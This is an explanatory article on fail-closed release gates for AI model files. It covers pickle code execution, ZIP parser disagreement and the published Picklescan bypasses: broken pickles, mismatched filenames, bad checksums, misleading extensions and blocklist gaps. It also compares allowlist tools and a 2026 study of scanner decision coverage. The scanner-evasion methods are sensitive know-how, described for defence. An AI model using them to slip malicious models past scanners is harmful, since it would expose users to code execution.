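# Fail-closed release checks for AI software: scanning every file and refusing what cannot be checked

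## Packages, archives, scanners and the two ways a check can fail

Like other software, AI models and related tools are distributed in packages, which users download and install, and in archives, which are single files that contain other files (commonly ZIP or tar files). The two public repositories that matter most here are the Python Package Index (PyPI), which hosts Python packages, and the Hub, where the company Hugging Face hosts models. Much of what they host comes from strangers, so the repositories and their users run automatic checks on the files.

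A release gate is an automatic check that a release has to pass before anyone publishes or installs it. It usually uses a scanner, a program that examines files for malicious code and returns a verdict on each. The scanner may be unable to check a file because the file is encrypted, damaged, too large or in a format it does not read, or because the scanner itself crashes. When that happens, a fail-open gate lets the file through and a fail-closed gate blocks it.

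### What a release contains and where checks take place

A release of an AI tool or model usually contains program code, configuration files and model weights, the numbers learned in training. Python code normally comes as a wheel, the standard installable package, which is a ZIP archive with a fixed layout. Weights come in several formats, including pickle, Python's own format for saved objects. A pickle file can run code when a program loads it. Safetensors files hold only numbers and a header, and GGUF stores a language model in one file for use on local machines.

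These formats can be nested. A checkpoint (a saved model) from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is by default a ZIP archive with a pickle inside, and a publisher can put that checkpoint inside a wheel or a tar file. A scanner that opens only the outer archive can miss code in the inner one.

Checks can take place at five points:

- **Build.** A second party can rebuild the package from its source code and compare the result byte for byte. Larson, in *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits* (2025), a white paper for the Python Software Foundation, rates this among the most potent ways to detect tampering between source and package. It takes some care: archives record things like the clock and the user name, and Python's own release process needs a long string of options to keep them out.
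- **Upload.** The repository can refuse a file. One rule at PyPI protects the users of every installer, including installers whose developers have not fixed anything yet.
- **Hosting.** The repository can scan what it stores. Hugging Face scans every file that users push to the Hub.
- **Install.** The installer can inspect the archive before it unpacks it. uv, a Python installer from the company Astral, has since 2025 refused ZIP files whose internal records contradict each other.
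- **Load.** The program that reads the weights can restrict what they may do. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, for this purpose.

An early check covers more people, but a late check examines the file as the user's own software reads it. A scanner at the repository can read the file differently, partly because of the ZIP format.

### The layout of a ZIP file

ZIP dates from 1989, when an archive might have to span several floppy disks, and it still has the structure that this required. A small archive with two files in it looks like this, from the first byte to the last:

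```
local header   model.py      sizes, CRC
contents of    model.py
local header   weights.pkl   sizes, CRC
contents of    weights.pkl
central directory
    model.py      sizes, CRC, position of its local header
    weights.pkl   sizes, CRC, position of its local header
end record     position of the central directory
```

Each file has a local header with its name, followed by its contents, usually compressed. The central directory, the archive's table of contents, follows all the files and repeats most of what the local headers contain. The end record gives the central directory's position.

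The CRC (cyclic redundancy check) is a 32-bit checksum of one file's contents. A program that unpacks the file can recompute the checksum and compare; a mismatch means that something damaged the data. The CRC offers no protection against an attacker, who can change the contents and write in a matching CRC. Some programs stop with an error when they find a mismatch, and others carry on. Astral added a rule against wrong checksums to uv's fast ZIP reader only in 2025.

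Because the format stores the same facts twice, a program can read an archive in two ways. It can start at the front and read each local header in turn, which lets an installer begin before the download has finished. Or it can start at the back, find the end record, and unpack only what the central directory lists. Both methods give the same files from an ordinary archive. But the format allows a program to "delete" a file by dropping it from the central directory while leaving its contents in place, and as Larson points out, it also allows two entries with the same name and different contents. A scanner that reads from the back and an installer that reads from the front can therefore get different files from the same archive. When this happens, which is called parser disagreement, the scanner can finish without an error and still not have examined what the user will install.

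### Why a pickle is a program

A pickle is a sequence of instructions that Python carries out one after another to rebuild data, whereas most file formats describe the data itself. Each instruction puts something on or takes something from a stack, which is a pile of values.

Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* starts with a harmless example, a single sentence saved as a pickle. Python's disassembler prints five instructions for it. `PROTO` gives the version of the format, and `FRAME` gives the length of what follows. `SHORT_BINUNICODE` puts the sentence on the stack, `MEMOIZE` saves it in case a later instruction needs it, and `STOP` ends the run and returns the value on top of the stack.

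Anything more complicated than text or numbers needs further instructions. To rebuild an object, Python has to find the class it belongs to and call it. `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` import a function or class by name and put it on the stack. `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function with them, and puts the result back. Nothing in the format limits `REDUCE` to functions that build objects, and a later example in the documentation makes use of that:

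1. `GLOBAL` imports `exec`, a built-in function that runs a piece of text as Python code.
2. The next few instructions put a line of Python on the stack, as text, and wrap it up as an argument.
3. `REDUCE` calls `exec` on the text, and the code runs.
4. The instructions of the original, harmless pickle follow, and the program that loaded the file gets the data it expected.

The code in the example only prints a taunt, but an attacker's code could do anything the user's account can do. A pickle can't contain functions, only the names of functions already on the machine. This hardly limits an attacker, because one of those functions is `exec`, which runs any Python code passed to it as a string.

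A scanner can read a pickle's instructions without running them. Hugging Face's import scan does this, listing everything a pickle would import and highlighting the suspicious names. The result is only as reliable as the list of suspicious names, which the company describes as a best effort.

Python executes a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so if the file breaks off halfway, loading ends in an error, but code placed before the break can already have run. A scanner that requires a well-formed file may therefore fail to check a broken pickle whose attack still works.

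### Hashes, signatures and manifests

Some checks compare a file with a record of what it should be, rather than looking for malicious code. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same hash. A signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed exactly those bytes. A manifest lists every file in a release with its hash.

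None of the three shows that a file is safe. Hugging Face states that signed uploads guarantee where a file came from but nothing about what it does. A matching hash for a whole ZIP archive doesn't guarantee that users get the same files, because two programs can read the same bytes differently and extract different files. A manifest of the files inside comes closer to describing what the user receives, if someone checks it. Every wheel contains a manifest named RECORD, and the wheel specification requires installers to compare the archive's contents with the filenames in it, but Larson found that no popular installer did.

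### Five verdicts and a gate with two answers

People tend to think of a scanner's result as "malicious" or "clean". Engineers at eBay who tested three scanners for AI models needed more categories than that. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, separated the cases in which a scanner finishes and finds something, finishes and finds nothing, does not cover the format, fails to reach a judgment, or breaks down. (They kept a sixth category for remarks that have no bearing on the threat under test, such as a note about licensing.) In plainer words, a scanner can return five verdicts, and a gate has two things it can do with them:

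| Verdict | What the scanner has established | Fail-open gate | Fail-closed gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | The file appears to contain malicious code | Block | Block |
| Clean | The scan finished and found nothing | Pass | Pass |
| Unsupported format | Nothing | Pass | Block |
| Incomplete | Nothing definite | Pass | Block |
| Error | Nothing | Pass | Block |

The two designs differ only in the last three rows, and no setting for those rows is neutral. A gate can retry later or call a second scanner, but if the verdict is still "incomplete" when the time runs out, the gate must either release the file or block it. A gate can also treat the three rows differently. For instance, if it blocks on errors but passes unsupported formats, it is fail-open for every format the scanner doesn't support.

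In code, the difference can be very small. A gate can block only files with the verdict "malicious", or it can pass only files with the verdict "clean". These two designs differ only when the scanner can't finish a file, so a team that tests its gate with one known virus and one harmless file will not learn which it has built. It would need to test a file that makes the scanner fail.

A gate may also lose the distinction between a failed scan and a malware finding before it makes any decision. Many scanners run as command-line programs and report through an exit status, a number that is zero when all went well. A nonzero status can mean that the scanner crashed, or that it worked and found malware. Lan and colleagues therefore did not treat a nonzero status alone as a failure; their software also read the scanner's printed output and findings.

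Their paper also distinguishes how often a scanner is right when it gives a verdict from how often it gives one, which a single accuracy score combines. The second is its decision coverage, the share of files it definitively judges malicious or clean. A fail-open gate lets the remaining files through unchecked, while a fail-closed gate holds them for a person to review, which adds delay and some work.

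### From "fail-safe defaults" to a Top 10 risk

The principle behind the fail-closed column is "fail-safe defaults", one of eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They credit it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965 and state it as follows: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system should refuse access unless it has a reason to grant it, rather than grant access unless it finds a reason to refuse.

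They support this by comparing what happens when each kind of mechanism has a bug. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse somebody who should get in. That person complains, and someone fixes it. A bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in somebody who should stay out, which may go unnoticed in normal use because that person has no reason to complain. The same holds for a release gate. A developer whose release is blocked will soon ask why, but when a gate passes files it never scanned, nobody complains and the gate appears to work.

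The third principle on the list, "complete mediation", requires a check on every access to every object. A gate must therefore check every file, including those inside nested archives, because a rule about failed scans does not cover a file that the gate never sent to the scanner.

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to stored data, and they thought their principles were most useful as warnings, not absolute rules. They also counted "unauthorized denial of use", where an intruder stops legitimate users from working, as a security violation. So a fail-closed gate has a security problem if an outsider can make it block legitimate releases at will, though a different problem from letting unchecked files through.

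The opposite of their principle is listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses from the American nonprofit MITRE. *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')", covers products that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state when a more secure one is available. The entry dates from 2008 and cites Saltzer and Schroeder. According to the entry, the usual motive is to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs down. Its main example is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. When the address table overflows, some switches send every message to every machine. An attacker on the network can flood the table and then read other people's traffic.

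In 2025 the weakness entered the much better-known OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical risks for web applications published by a nonprofit foundation for software security. It falls under the tenth category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) called the category brand-new. It is new compared with recent editions, but the 2004 Top 10 covered the subject under "Improper Error Handling", where MITRE also lists CWE-636.

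MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* gives the 24 weaknesses that OWASP filed under the heading. CWE-636 is one of them, and several others describe the coding slips by which a gate can become fail-open without anyone having decided that it should:

- *Unchecked Return Value*: the gate calls the scanner and never looks at whether the call succeeded.
- *Detection of Error Condition Without Action*: the gate writes the error to a log and moves on to the next file.
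- *Missing Default Case in Multiple Condition Expression*: the code has a branch for "malicious" and one for "clean", and a file with any other verdict falls through to whatever comes next.

### The browser that gets no answer

The clearest argument against failing open comes from web browsers, which did it for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it before it expires, but browsers then need to learn that it was revoked. For a long time, they queried the authority when they came across a certificate, mostly through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

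In Mozilla's 2009 bug report *OCSP bypass with tryLater in responseStatus*, a developer sorted the possible outcomes into a valid answer that the certificate is good, a valid answer that it is bad, and "anything else". These groups correspond to the rows of the scanner's table. The last group included replies that were missing, garbled, badly signed or vague, such as "try later". Firefox had a setting that rejected certificates in all the cases in this last group, but it was off by default.

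Browser makers call fail-closed "hard-fail" and fail-open "soft-fail", and they had decent reasons for using soft-fail in revocation checks. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a Chrome developer, explains that connections fail at random and that hotel networks often block everything, including the certificate authority's servers, until the guest logs in. And if every browser refused to proceed without an answer, anyone who took down an authority's servers would also take down many websites. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* adds that few browsers sent these queries at first, so the authorities neglected the servers. By the time the queries came in large numbers, the servers were too unreliable for browsers to depend on.

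But an attacker exploiting a stolen certificate has to sit between the user and the website, and from there can nearly always intercept the query to the authority too. If the attacker discards the query, the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. The same developer's earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compares the soft-fail check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check might work 99% of the time and still be worthless, because the user needs it in the remaining 1%.

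An attacker can bypass any check that passes what it cannot evaluate, if the attacker can make the evaluation fail. Reliable performance under normal conditions does not prevent this, because the attacker chooses when to cause the failure.

How far this applies to scanners depends on how easily an attacker can cause the failure. The 2014 post makes an exception for signed programs and documents that arrive by email, where soft-fail checks do some good because an attacker who can send an email usually cannot also cut the recipient's connection to the authority. This exception does not extend to release gates, because whoever wrote the malicious file also controlled its format, size, nesting, encryption and damage, all of which can cause a scan to fail. Unlike an attacker on the web, someone who uploads a package does not need a position on the network and only needs to know what the scanner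 cannot read.

The objection about knocked-out servers applies less well to release checks. If an odd file makes the scanner fail and the gate blocks it, the loss falls on whoever submitted the file. But if the scanning service itself goes down, a fail-closed gate stops everyone's releases, just as an OCSP outage would have stopped everyone's browsing. Reducing that risk requires a more reliable scanner or a backup.

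Browsers have since reduced this dilemma by fetching revocation data in advance. In 2012 Chrome began distributing lists of revoked certificates through its update system, so that an attacker would have to block updates continuously, not just during the attack. As of August 2025 Chrome's list held about 1% of all revocations, some 35,000 out of four million. According to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025), Firefox on desktop computers now keeps a compressed local copy of all revocations for publicly logged certificates, refreshes it every 12 hours, and checks it on each new secure connection. This requires about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day. With a local list, the browser seldom has to decide what to do when a server doesn't answer. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* sets hard fail as the aim wherever possible, which is much more practical when answers are almost always available.

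### Where failing open is right

A fire door should fail open, because people inside may die if the power goes out and an electric lock stays shut, which is worse than a burglary. Lock builders call this "fail-safe", which is confusing because Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" mean that the door stays shut. In both cases, "safe" refers to the outcome that does less harm. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's rule with a shop's emergency exit. The exit has two defaults: it is closed to people outside, and it opens, with an alarm, for people inside who need to get out.

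The right default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and whether anyone would benefit from causing the check to fail. For most software releases, the gate should block when the scanner cannot check a file. A wrongly blocked release can go out the next day, after someone has looked at it, while a malicious release may run on thousands of machines before anyone notices, and detecting it later does not undo that. The choice is harder when the gate blocks an urgent security fix while attackers are already using the flaw it repairs, because the delay also does harm. A sensible gate therefore lets a named person override the block and records the decision. The exception then depends on that person's judgment about the release, and an attacker cannot trigger it just by sending a file that the scanner fails to open.

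## Picklescan on Hugging Face: scan errors that counted as no finding

Hugging Face's import scan uses Picklescan, an open-source program that checks the names a pickle would import against a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous. In *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), the research team at JFrog, a software supply-chain security company, described Picklescan as the most popular scanner for pickle models.

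In 2025, researchers found several ways to build a harmful model file that Picklescan could not scan but a user's software would still load. In most of these cases, Picklescan correctly reported an error. Harm could follow if whoever received the error treated the file as if the scan had found nothing wrong.

### What the Hub does with a scan result

Picklescan reports failed scans separately from clean ones. Its PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists three exit codes: 0 if the scan found no malware, 1 if it found some, and 2 if the scan failed. A program that calls Picklescan and reacts only to exit code 1 is fail-open.

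The Hub shows scan results as badges next to the files. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, which describes the antivirus scan of every file, a file without an "ok" or "infected" badge could be waiting for its scan, being scanned, or the cause of a scan error. The missing badge looks the same in all three cases, though a visitor who finds no badge on a year-old file can guess that something went wrong, because scans take up to a few minutes.

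Neither a warning nor a failed scan seems to prevent downloads. When a scan marks a file as unsafe, the Hub shows users a message and advises the owner to remove the file, but Hugging Face does not mention blocking downloads. In a case from May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a model on the Hub whose files ran shell commands, read system files and opened outside connections as soon as PyTorch loaded them. On the day of the report, its status was "Flagged as unsafe but still publicly accessible". In June 2025, JFrog's researchers downloaded a public model whose scan on the Hub had ended in an error, and used it as their example of a flaw in Picklescan.

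The Hub mostly labels files and leaves the decision to the user. Hugging Face says openly that users are responsible for checking whether something is safe. Many people never see the labels, because they load a model by giving its name in a line of code and don't open its web page. Those who do open the page see warnings on harmless files too. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a language model for the flair library, with over a million downloads, in which the Hub highlights several imports as suspicious. They had to go through the model's operations and then the library's source code by hand to establish that the model was harmless, which few users will do.

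### Two models with broken pickles

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found malicious code in two models on the Hub that none of the Hub's scanners had flagged as unsafe. Each model contained a reverse shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer by connecting it to the attacker's server. The company called the evasion technique "nullifAI" and thought the models looked more like a trial of a new method than an attack in progress.

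These files were 7z archives instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP archives, which ReversingLabs considers the likely reason Picklescan did not flag them. Picklescan did not support 7z, and the Hub treated the unsupported format as no finding. Using 7z also weakened the attack, because PyTorch's ordinary loading function cannot open 7z archives either. A victim would have had to unpack the file some other way first.

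The second, more important oddity was that the pickle became invalid shortly after the harmful instructions at its start. To test how a scanner handles such a file, the researchers built a harmless pickle that writes a line of text to a new file, and a copy of it with a defect near the end. Picklescan gave the expected warning about the intact version, but for the damaged copy it reported an error and no dangerous function. Loading the damaged copy in Python also ended in an error, but only after the new text file had been written to disk.

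The two programs go through the same file in a different order:

| Part of the work | Python's loader | Picklescan in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions at the start | Runs them | Checks that they are valid |
| Invalid instruction after them | Stops with an error | Stops with an error |
| Search for dangerous functions | Does none | Never gets there |

A damaged pickle can still do harm, because the code before the damage runs. Checking first that a file is valid therefore doesn't suit pickles, though it is sensible for most formats, since a damaged spreadsheet that won't open can do little harm. When Picklescan reached the invalid instruction, it had already read enough to classify the file as malicious, but it discarded the file as unreadable.

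ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed Picklescan to identify threats in broken pickles, as CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* confirmed. Picklescan could then label this kind of file "malicious" instead of reporting an "error". The change did not affect how files that still cause an error are handled, and there are other ways to cause one. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes an earlier attack, PickleCloak. One version of it crashes the scanner by triggering an exception just after the harmful code has run.

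### Mismatched names, misleading extensions and bad checksums

The CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, includes three later flaws. Each can be used to make Picklescan stop scanning a file that PyTorch still loads.

**Mismatched filenames (CVE-2025-1944).** Picklescan opened archives with Python's built-in ZIP module, which raises an error if a file's name in its local header differs from the one in the central directory. PyTorch's ZIP reader ignores the difference. According to *CVE-2025-1944* by Sonatype, whose researcher found the flaw, an attacker who altered one of the two names could crash the scan with a model that would still load. NIST's *CVE-2025-1944* (2025) gives the publication date as 10 March 2025. By version 0.0.23, Picklescan had fixed this flaw and three others that Sonatype reported. The others involved altered flag bits in a ZIP file, files that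 the scanner overlooked because of their extensions, and a gap in the blocklist.

**Misleading file extensions (CVE-2025-10155).** Picklescan used a file's extension to decide how to read it. If a plain pickle had an extension common for PyTorch models, such as `.bin`, the scanner tried to read it as a PyTorch file and failed. JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) reports that Picklescan then returned an error instead of falling back on its ordinary pickle scan, which would have caught the threat. PyTorch could still load the file because it determines a file's format from its contents.

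**Bad checksums (CVE-2025-10156).** Python's ZIP module also raises an error when a CRC checksum is wrong, and Picklescan then abandoned its scan of the whole archive. JFrog found that PyTorch's build settings turn off the CRC check, so PyTorch loads the archive anyway.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1944, mismatched filenames | before 0.0.23 | 0.0.23 | 5.3 |
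| CVE-2025-10155, misleading extension | up to 0.0.30 | 0.0.31 | 9.3 |
| CVE-2025-10156, bad checksum | up to 0.0.30 | 0.0.31 | 9.3 |

The first and third flaws have nearly the same effect, so the gap between their scores reflects differences in the scorers' judgment more than a difference in danger.

In each case the scanner failed visibly. Picklescan returned an error about a bad ZIP file in the case described in JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via ZIP file bad CRC* (2025), which nevertheless warns about a user loading a "file incorrectly considered safe". The attack works only if a person or program treats that error as permission to load the file. JFrog's own demonstration script in *PyTorch Users at Risk* avoids this mistake by checking Picklescan's error flag first and stopping if a scan has failed.

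JFrog reported its findings on 29 June 2025, and the fix came out on 2 September. For those nine weeks, a gate that relied on Picklescan and let files through when their scans failed was open to both of JFrog's error-based attacks. A gate that blocked every file with a failed scan would have stopped both, and the earlier filename attack, without a fix. It would not have helped against flaws where the scan finishes but misses something. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) records one such flaw in August 2025. A fault in how Picklescan parsed pickles let malicious files past Picklescan, another scanner called ModelScan and the Hub's online scanners.

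### A more tolerant scanner or a stricter gate

Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. The first is to make the scanner as tolerant as the loader. Sonatype recommended a ZIP reader that copes with small inconsistencies and still extracts what it can. For the checksum flaw, *GHSA-mjqp-26hc-grxg* (2025), an advisory in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, recommends that Picklescan not fail on a bad CRC, especially if PyTorch doesn't check it. The aim is to keep the scanner and PyTorch from parsing the same file differently.

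The Hub does not block files, so a scan error there only leaves a badge missing. A tolerant scanner helps because a completed scan can produce a warning. It also helps a fail-closed gate, because a person doesn't need to look at a file with a definite verdict.

But somebody has to discover each of the loader's tolerances and copy it into the scanner. The code in the OSV entry gives an example. By the summer of 2025 Picklescan already had a "relaxed" ZIP reader that no longer compared the two filenames, but it still enforced the checksum, so the proposed change was to relax that as well. Nobody can be sure that there are no more checks to relax. Even a more tolerant scanner can't read an encrypted file without the password. Safety's *Picklescan*, a page of release notes, records that version 0.0.24 made the scanner "degrade gracefully" on password-protected ZIP files. This is an improvement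 if it means that one such file no longer stops the scan of a whole folder, but the scanner still needs to report to the gate that it could not read the protected contents.

The second remedy is to reject any malformed file. If the names differ, the checksum is wrong or the pickle breaks off, the file does not pass, even if some loader would accept it. This check requires no knowledge of how PyTorch behaves. JFrog similarly advises organisations that if an automated scan fails "for any reason", they should remove the model at once and keep it from spreading internally. This advice is compatible with JFrog's request for a more tolerant scanner, because the strict rule applies to whatever that scanner still cannot handle.

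The strict rule can block legitimate models, as JFrog's own example shows. The model with the bad checksum was `jina-embeddings-v2-base-en`, a public model from Jina AI that turns text into lists of numbers so that programs can compare meanings. JFrog chose it because of its checksum and did not suggest that it contained anything harmful. Picklescan and the scan on the Hub both returned errors on it. A gate that rejects malformed archives would have blocked the model over a defect that has no effect when PyTorch loads the file.

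A bad checksum can also result from a publisher's deliberate choice. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) documents a setting that makes PyTorch skip the checksums, which it writes by default, when it saves a model. PyTorch will still load the resulting archive, but other programs may warn about it or fail to unpack it. JFrog doesn't explain how the Jina file got its defect, and neither JFrog nor Sonatype counted how many public models have such a defect. The Jina file shows that a strict rule blocks some legitimate files, but not what share of them.

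The best fix for a blocked model of this kind is for the publisher to save it again with correct checksums. A user can also load the model in PyTorch's restricted mode and save a new copy, but that copy will have a different hash from the publisher's file, so nobody can check it against the publisher's records.

A wrong checksum doesn't move the contents, and a tolerant scanner extracts the same bytes as PyTorch. With mismatched filenames, programs may pick out different files under the same name, which is a form of parser disagreement. It seems reasonable for a gate to pass a file like Jina's if the scanner has read all of it despite the checksum and has recorded the defect, and to reject an archive whose two sets of records contradict each other. JFrog similarly asked for Picklescan to warn about the checksum and still scan the contents. The gate should not release a file when the only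 scan result is "bad ZIP file".

### Blocklists and the functions nobody listed

Even if Picklescan could read every file to the end, it would still fail open, because its blocklist lets through any function that its maintainers have not listed. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission rather than exclusion applies to functions as well as to whole files.

Python has a very large number of functions, and several can run other code indirectly. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx reported some that were missing from the blocklist. Picklescan's author promptly added them, and Hugging Face soon deployed the new version. The researchers then found another such function in Python's standard library, and later used one from PyTorch to make the point that listing all of Python would still not be enough.

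CVE-2025-10157, another of JFrog's 2025 findings, was also fixed in version 0.0.31. It arose because Picklescan compared full module names. A module is a named collection of functions and can contain other modules. If the blocklist named the outer module, an import from an inner one did not match, so Picklescan rated it "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". A gate that blocks only "dangerous" files lets a "suspicious" one through by default.

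Gaps have continued to appear in 2026. The most serious is in OSV's *CVE-2026-3490* (2026), published in June with the maximum severity of 10.0. The blocklist had omitted a standard Python function that finds any other function by name. An attacker could use it to reach everything else on the blocklist without the dangerous name appearing as an import. Version 1.0.4 fixed this and a second gap, described in AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)*. releasealert.dev's *mmaitre314/picklescan* lists two more bypasses, which affect versions before 1.0.1 and before 1.0.3. By late June, stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan* had counted 15 published vulnerabilities for 2026, against 7 for all of 2025. This comparison overstates the increase, because some of the 2026 entries describe versions that the author had replaced in 2025.

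JFrog still prefers a well-maintained blocklist backed by a dedicated research team, which is also what it sells. An allowlist permits only approved functions, and JFrog argues that one that is too strict slows development, delays releases and tempts developers to switch the protection off. Experience with PyTorch's own allowlist provides some evidence for the concern about developers.

### Three allowlists for pickles

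PyTorch's loader has had `weights_only` switched on by default since version 2.6. With this setting, it accepts only the functions and classes needed to rebuild ordinary weights, plus some basic types, and refuses to import anything else. This limits the code a pickle can reach, but PyTorch warns that a hostile file may still crash the program or corrupt its memory.

If a pickle needs a function that is not on the list, loading stops with an error. PyTorch's error message gives the user two options, to add the function to the list or to reload the file with the restriction off, and advises taking either only if the user trusts the source. It also warns that reloading without the restriction will likely succeed but can run arbitrary code. The check fails closed, but a user can override it with one argument in a line of code.

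Kellas and colleagues looked at Hub repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found in March 2025 that 44.9% still contained a pickle, although safetensors had been available since 2022. Of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickles, they could analyse 1,426. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one model used a function that the restricted loader refuses. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some library developers avoid these refusals by switching the restriction off in their own software. The flair library does this, so its users lose the protection without choosing to.

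**Fickling.** The security company Trail of Bits released an allowlist scanner in September 2025 as part of Fickling, its tool for analysing pickles. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* sets out four conditions for an import to count as safe:

- It cannot run code or lead to code running, in any form.
- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of an object.
- It cannot import other Python objects or get hold of ones already loaded.
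- It cannot start another round of unpickling, even indirectly.

The developers reviewed 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hub repositories and put the harmless imports on a list of approved ones. A short list was enough because most models use the same few imports. One line of code at the start of a program makes Fickling check every import while a pickle loads and stop at the first one that isn't approved. Users can add imports to the list if they are sure of a file.

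In the company's test, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. The malicious files were clean files with harmful code inserted. The clean files came from public Hub repositories, as did the files used to build the allowlist, so the share that passes may well be lower for unusual or in-house models. Results also depend on which part of Fickling a gate calls. When Pradhan and colleagues ran its general safety analysis on popular models, it caught every attack but also flagged nearly all the harmless models, which would make it useless as an automatic gate.

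A single allowlist for all models is bound to be too narrow for some and too broad for others. PickleBall (Kellas et al., CCS 2025) generates separate lists for each library that produces models. It starts from the library's source code and the class of object that the model should be. It works out which types of data such an object can contain, then which types those can contain, and so on, noting which functions Python needs to rebuild each one. It then produces two lists, one of things a pickle may import and a much shorter one of functions it may also call. For most of the libraries in the study, the first list had between 750 and 1,100 entries and the second about 60.

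PickleBall enforces the lists when a model loads. If a pickle imports something that is not on them, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Models often contain unneeded leftovers from training, and the placeholders prevent these from blocking a model that is otherwise fine. The check is still fail-closed because the unapproved function never runs.

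The researchers compared four tools on 84 malicious models, nearly all from the Hub, and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. ModelScan, like Picklescan, uses a blocklist. ModelTracer loads the model and watches for a few suspicious requests to the operating system.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 75 | 236 |
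| ModelTracer | Blocklist, while the model loads | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch restricted loading | One allowlist | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 84 | 201 |

Both allowlists blocked every malicious model, but they also rejected many harmless ones. The test put PyTorch's loader at a disadvantage, because its list is meant for plain weights and the researchers deliberately chose libraries with their own model classes. Of the 51 harmless models PickleBall rejected, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition software. These were rejected mostly because they referred to the same functions by inconsistent names. Generating a list takes a median of 14 seconds, once per library version, and checking adds about 2% to loading time, so speed is not much of an obstacle. Preparation is a bigger one, since the researchers had to edit the source code of five of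 the 16 libraries by hand before their program could analyse it.

An allowlist of approved names can fail if an attacker replaces the code behind one of them, as Pradhan and colleagues showed in July 2026. In one of their attacks, the victim first installs a malicious Python package that replaces a harmless, approved class with a version that runs code. Loading the pickle then uses the attacker's version under the approved name. This defeated PyTorch's restricted loading in almost every trial. Needing the victim to install a malicious package is a major limitation, since that step alone often lets the attacker in. But model pages do include instructions to install extra packages, and a gate that checks only the model will miss malicious code in the package.

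The same tests show that Hugging Face has partly moved to an allowlist. The open-source Picklescan and ModelScan detected none of the new attacks. The Hub's version of Picklescan, which Pradhan and colleagues describe as combining a blocklist with an allowlist, marked the examples of two of the three attacks as suspicious because they used imports it did not recognise. It missed the third, which used a replaced class.

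## A 2026 test of three model scanners: how often they reach a verdict

In *Beyond F1*, Lan and colleagues measured the accuracy and decision coverage of three open-source scanners. The scanner with perfect accuracy scores gave a verdict on just under half of the labelled test cases.

### The scanners and the test files

The security company Protect AI built ModelScan, starting from Picklescan and adding support for formats used by TensorFlow and Keras, two other machine-learning libraries. According to its documentation page, *ModelScan*, the tool reads a model file as plain bytes, without loading the model, and looks for code patterns known to be unsafe.

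ModelAudit, made by Promptfoo, a company that builds testing tools for AI applications, has a much broader scope. Promptfoo's *Model Scanning* mentions more than 30 format scanners, which look for dangerous pickle instructions as well as problems such as passwords left in a file, hidden executable programs and licence issues. The third scanner was Fickling, the pickle analyser from Trail of Bits.

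The researchers built all 170 test files themselves and grouped them into 145 families. A family is one underlying file together with any renamed copies, so a file with four copies counts once. Most families contain a single file. They fall into three groups:

- **70 malicious families.** In 60 of these, the file runs harmful code when a program loads it. The other ten are polyglots, files that are valid in more than one format at once.
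- **65 benign families.** These are 50 harmless control files and 15 harmless checkpoints.
- **10 malformed families.** These are damaged or cut-off pickles. The researchers deliberately gave them no label, so they don't count towards any accuracy score.

The researchers labeled each file according to what they had built it to do, regardless of the scanners' results. They ran each scanner on every file, offline and with a time limit, and reviewed all 510 results.

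### Decision coverage and the usual accuracy scores

The usual scores are calculated from four counts. A true positive (TP) is a malicious file that the scanner flags, and a false positive (FP) is a harmless file that it flags. A true negative (TN) is a harmless file that it calls clean, and a false negative (FN) is a malicious file that it calls clean. These counts cover every labelled file that receives a definite verdict.

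```
decision coverage = (TP + FP + TN + FN) / all labelled families
precision         = TP / (TP + FP)
recall            = TP / (TP + FN)
F1                = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

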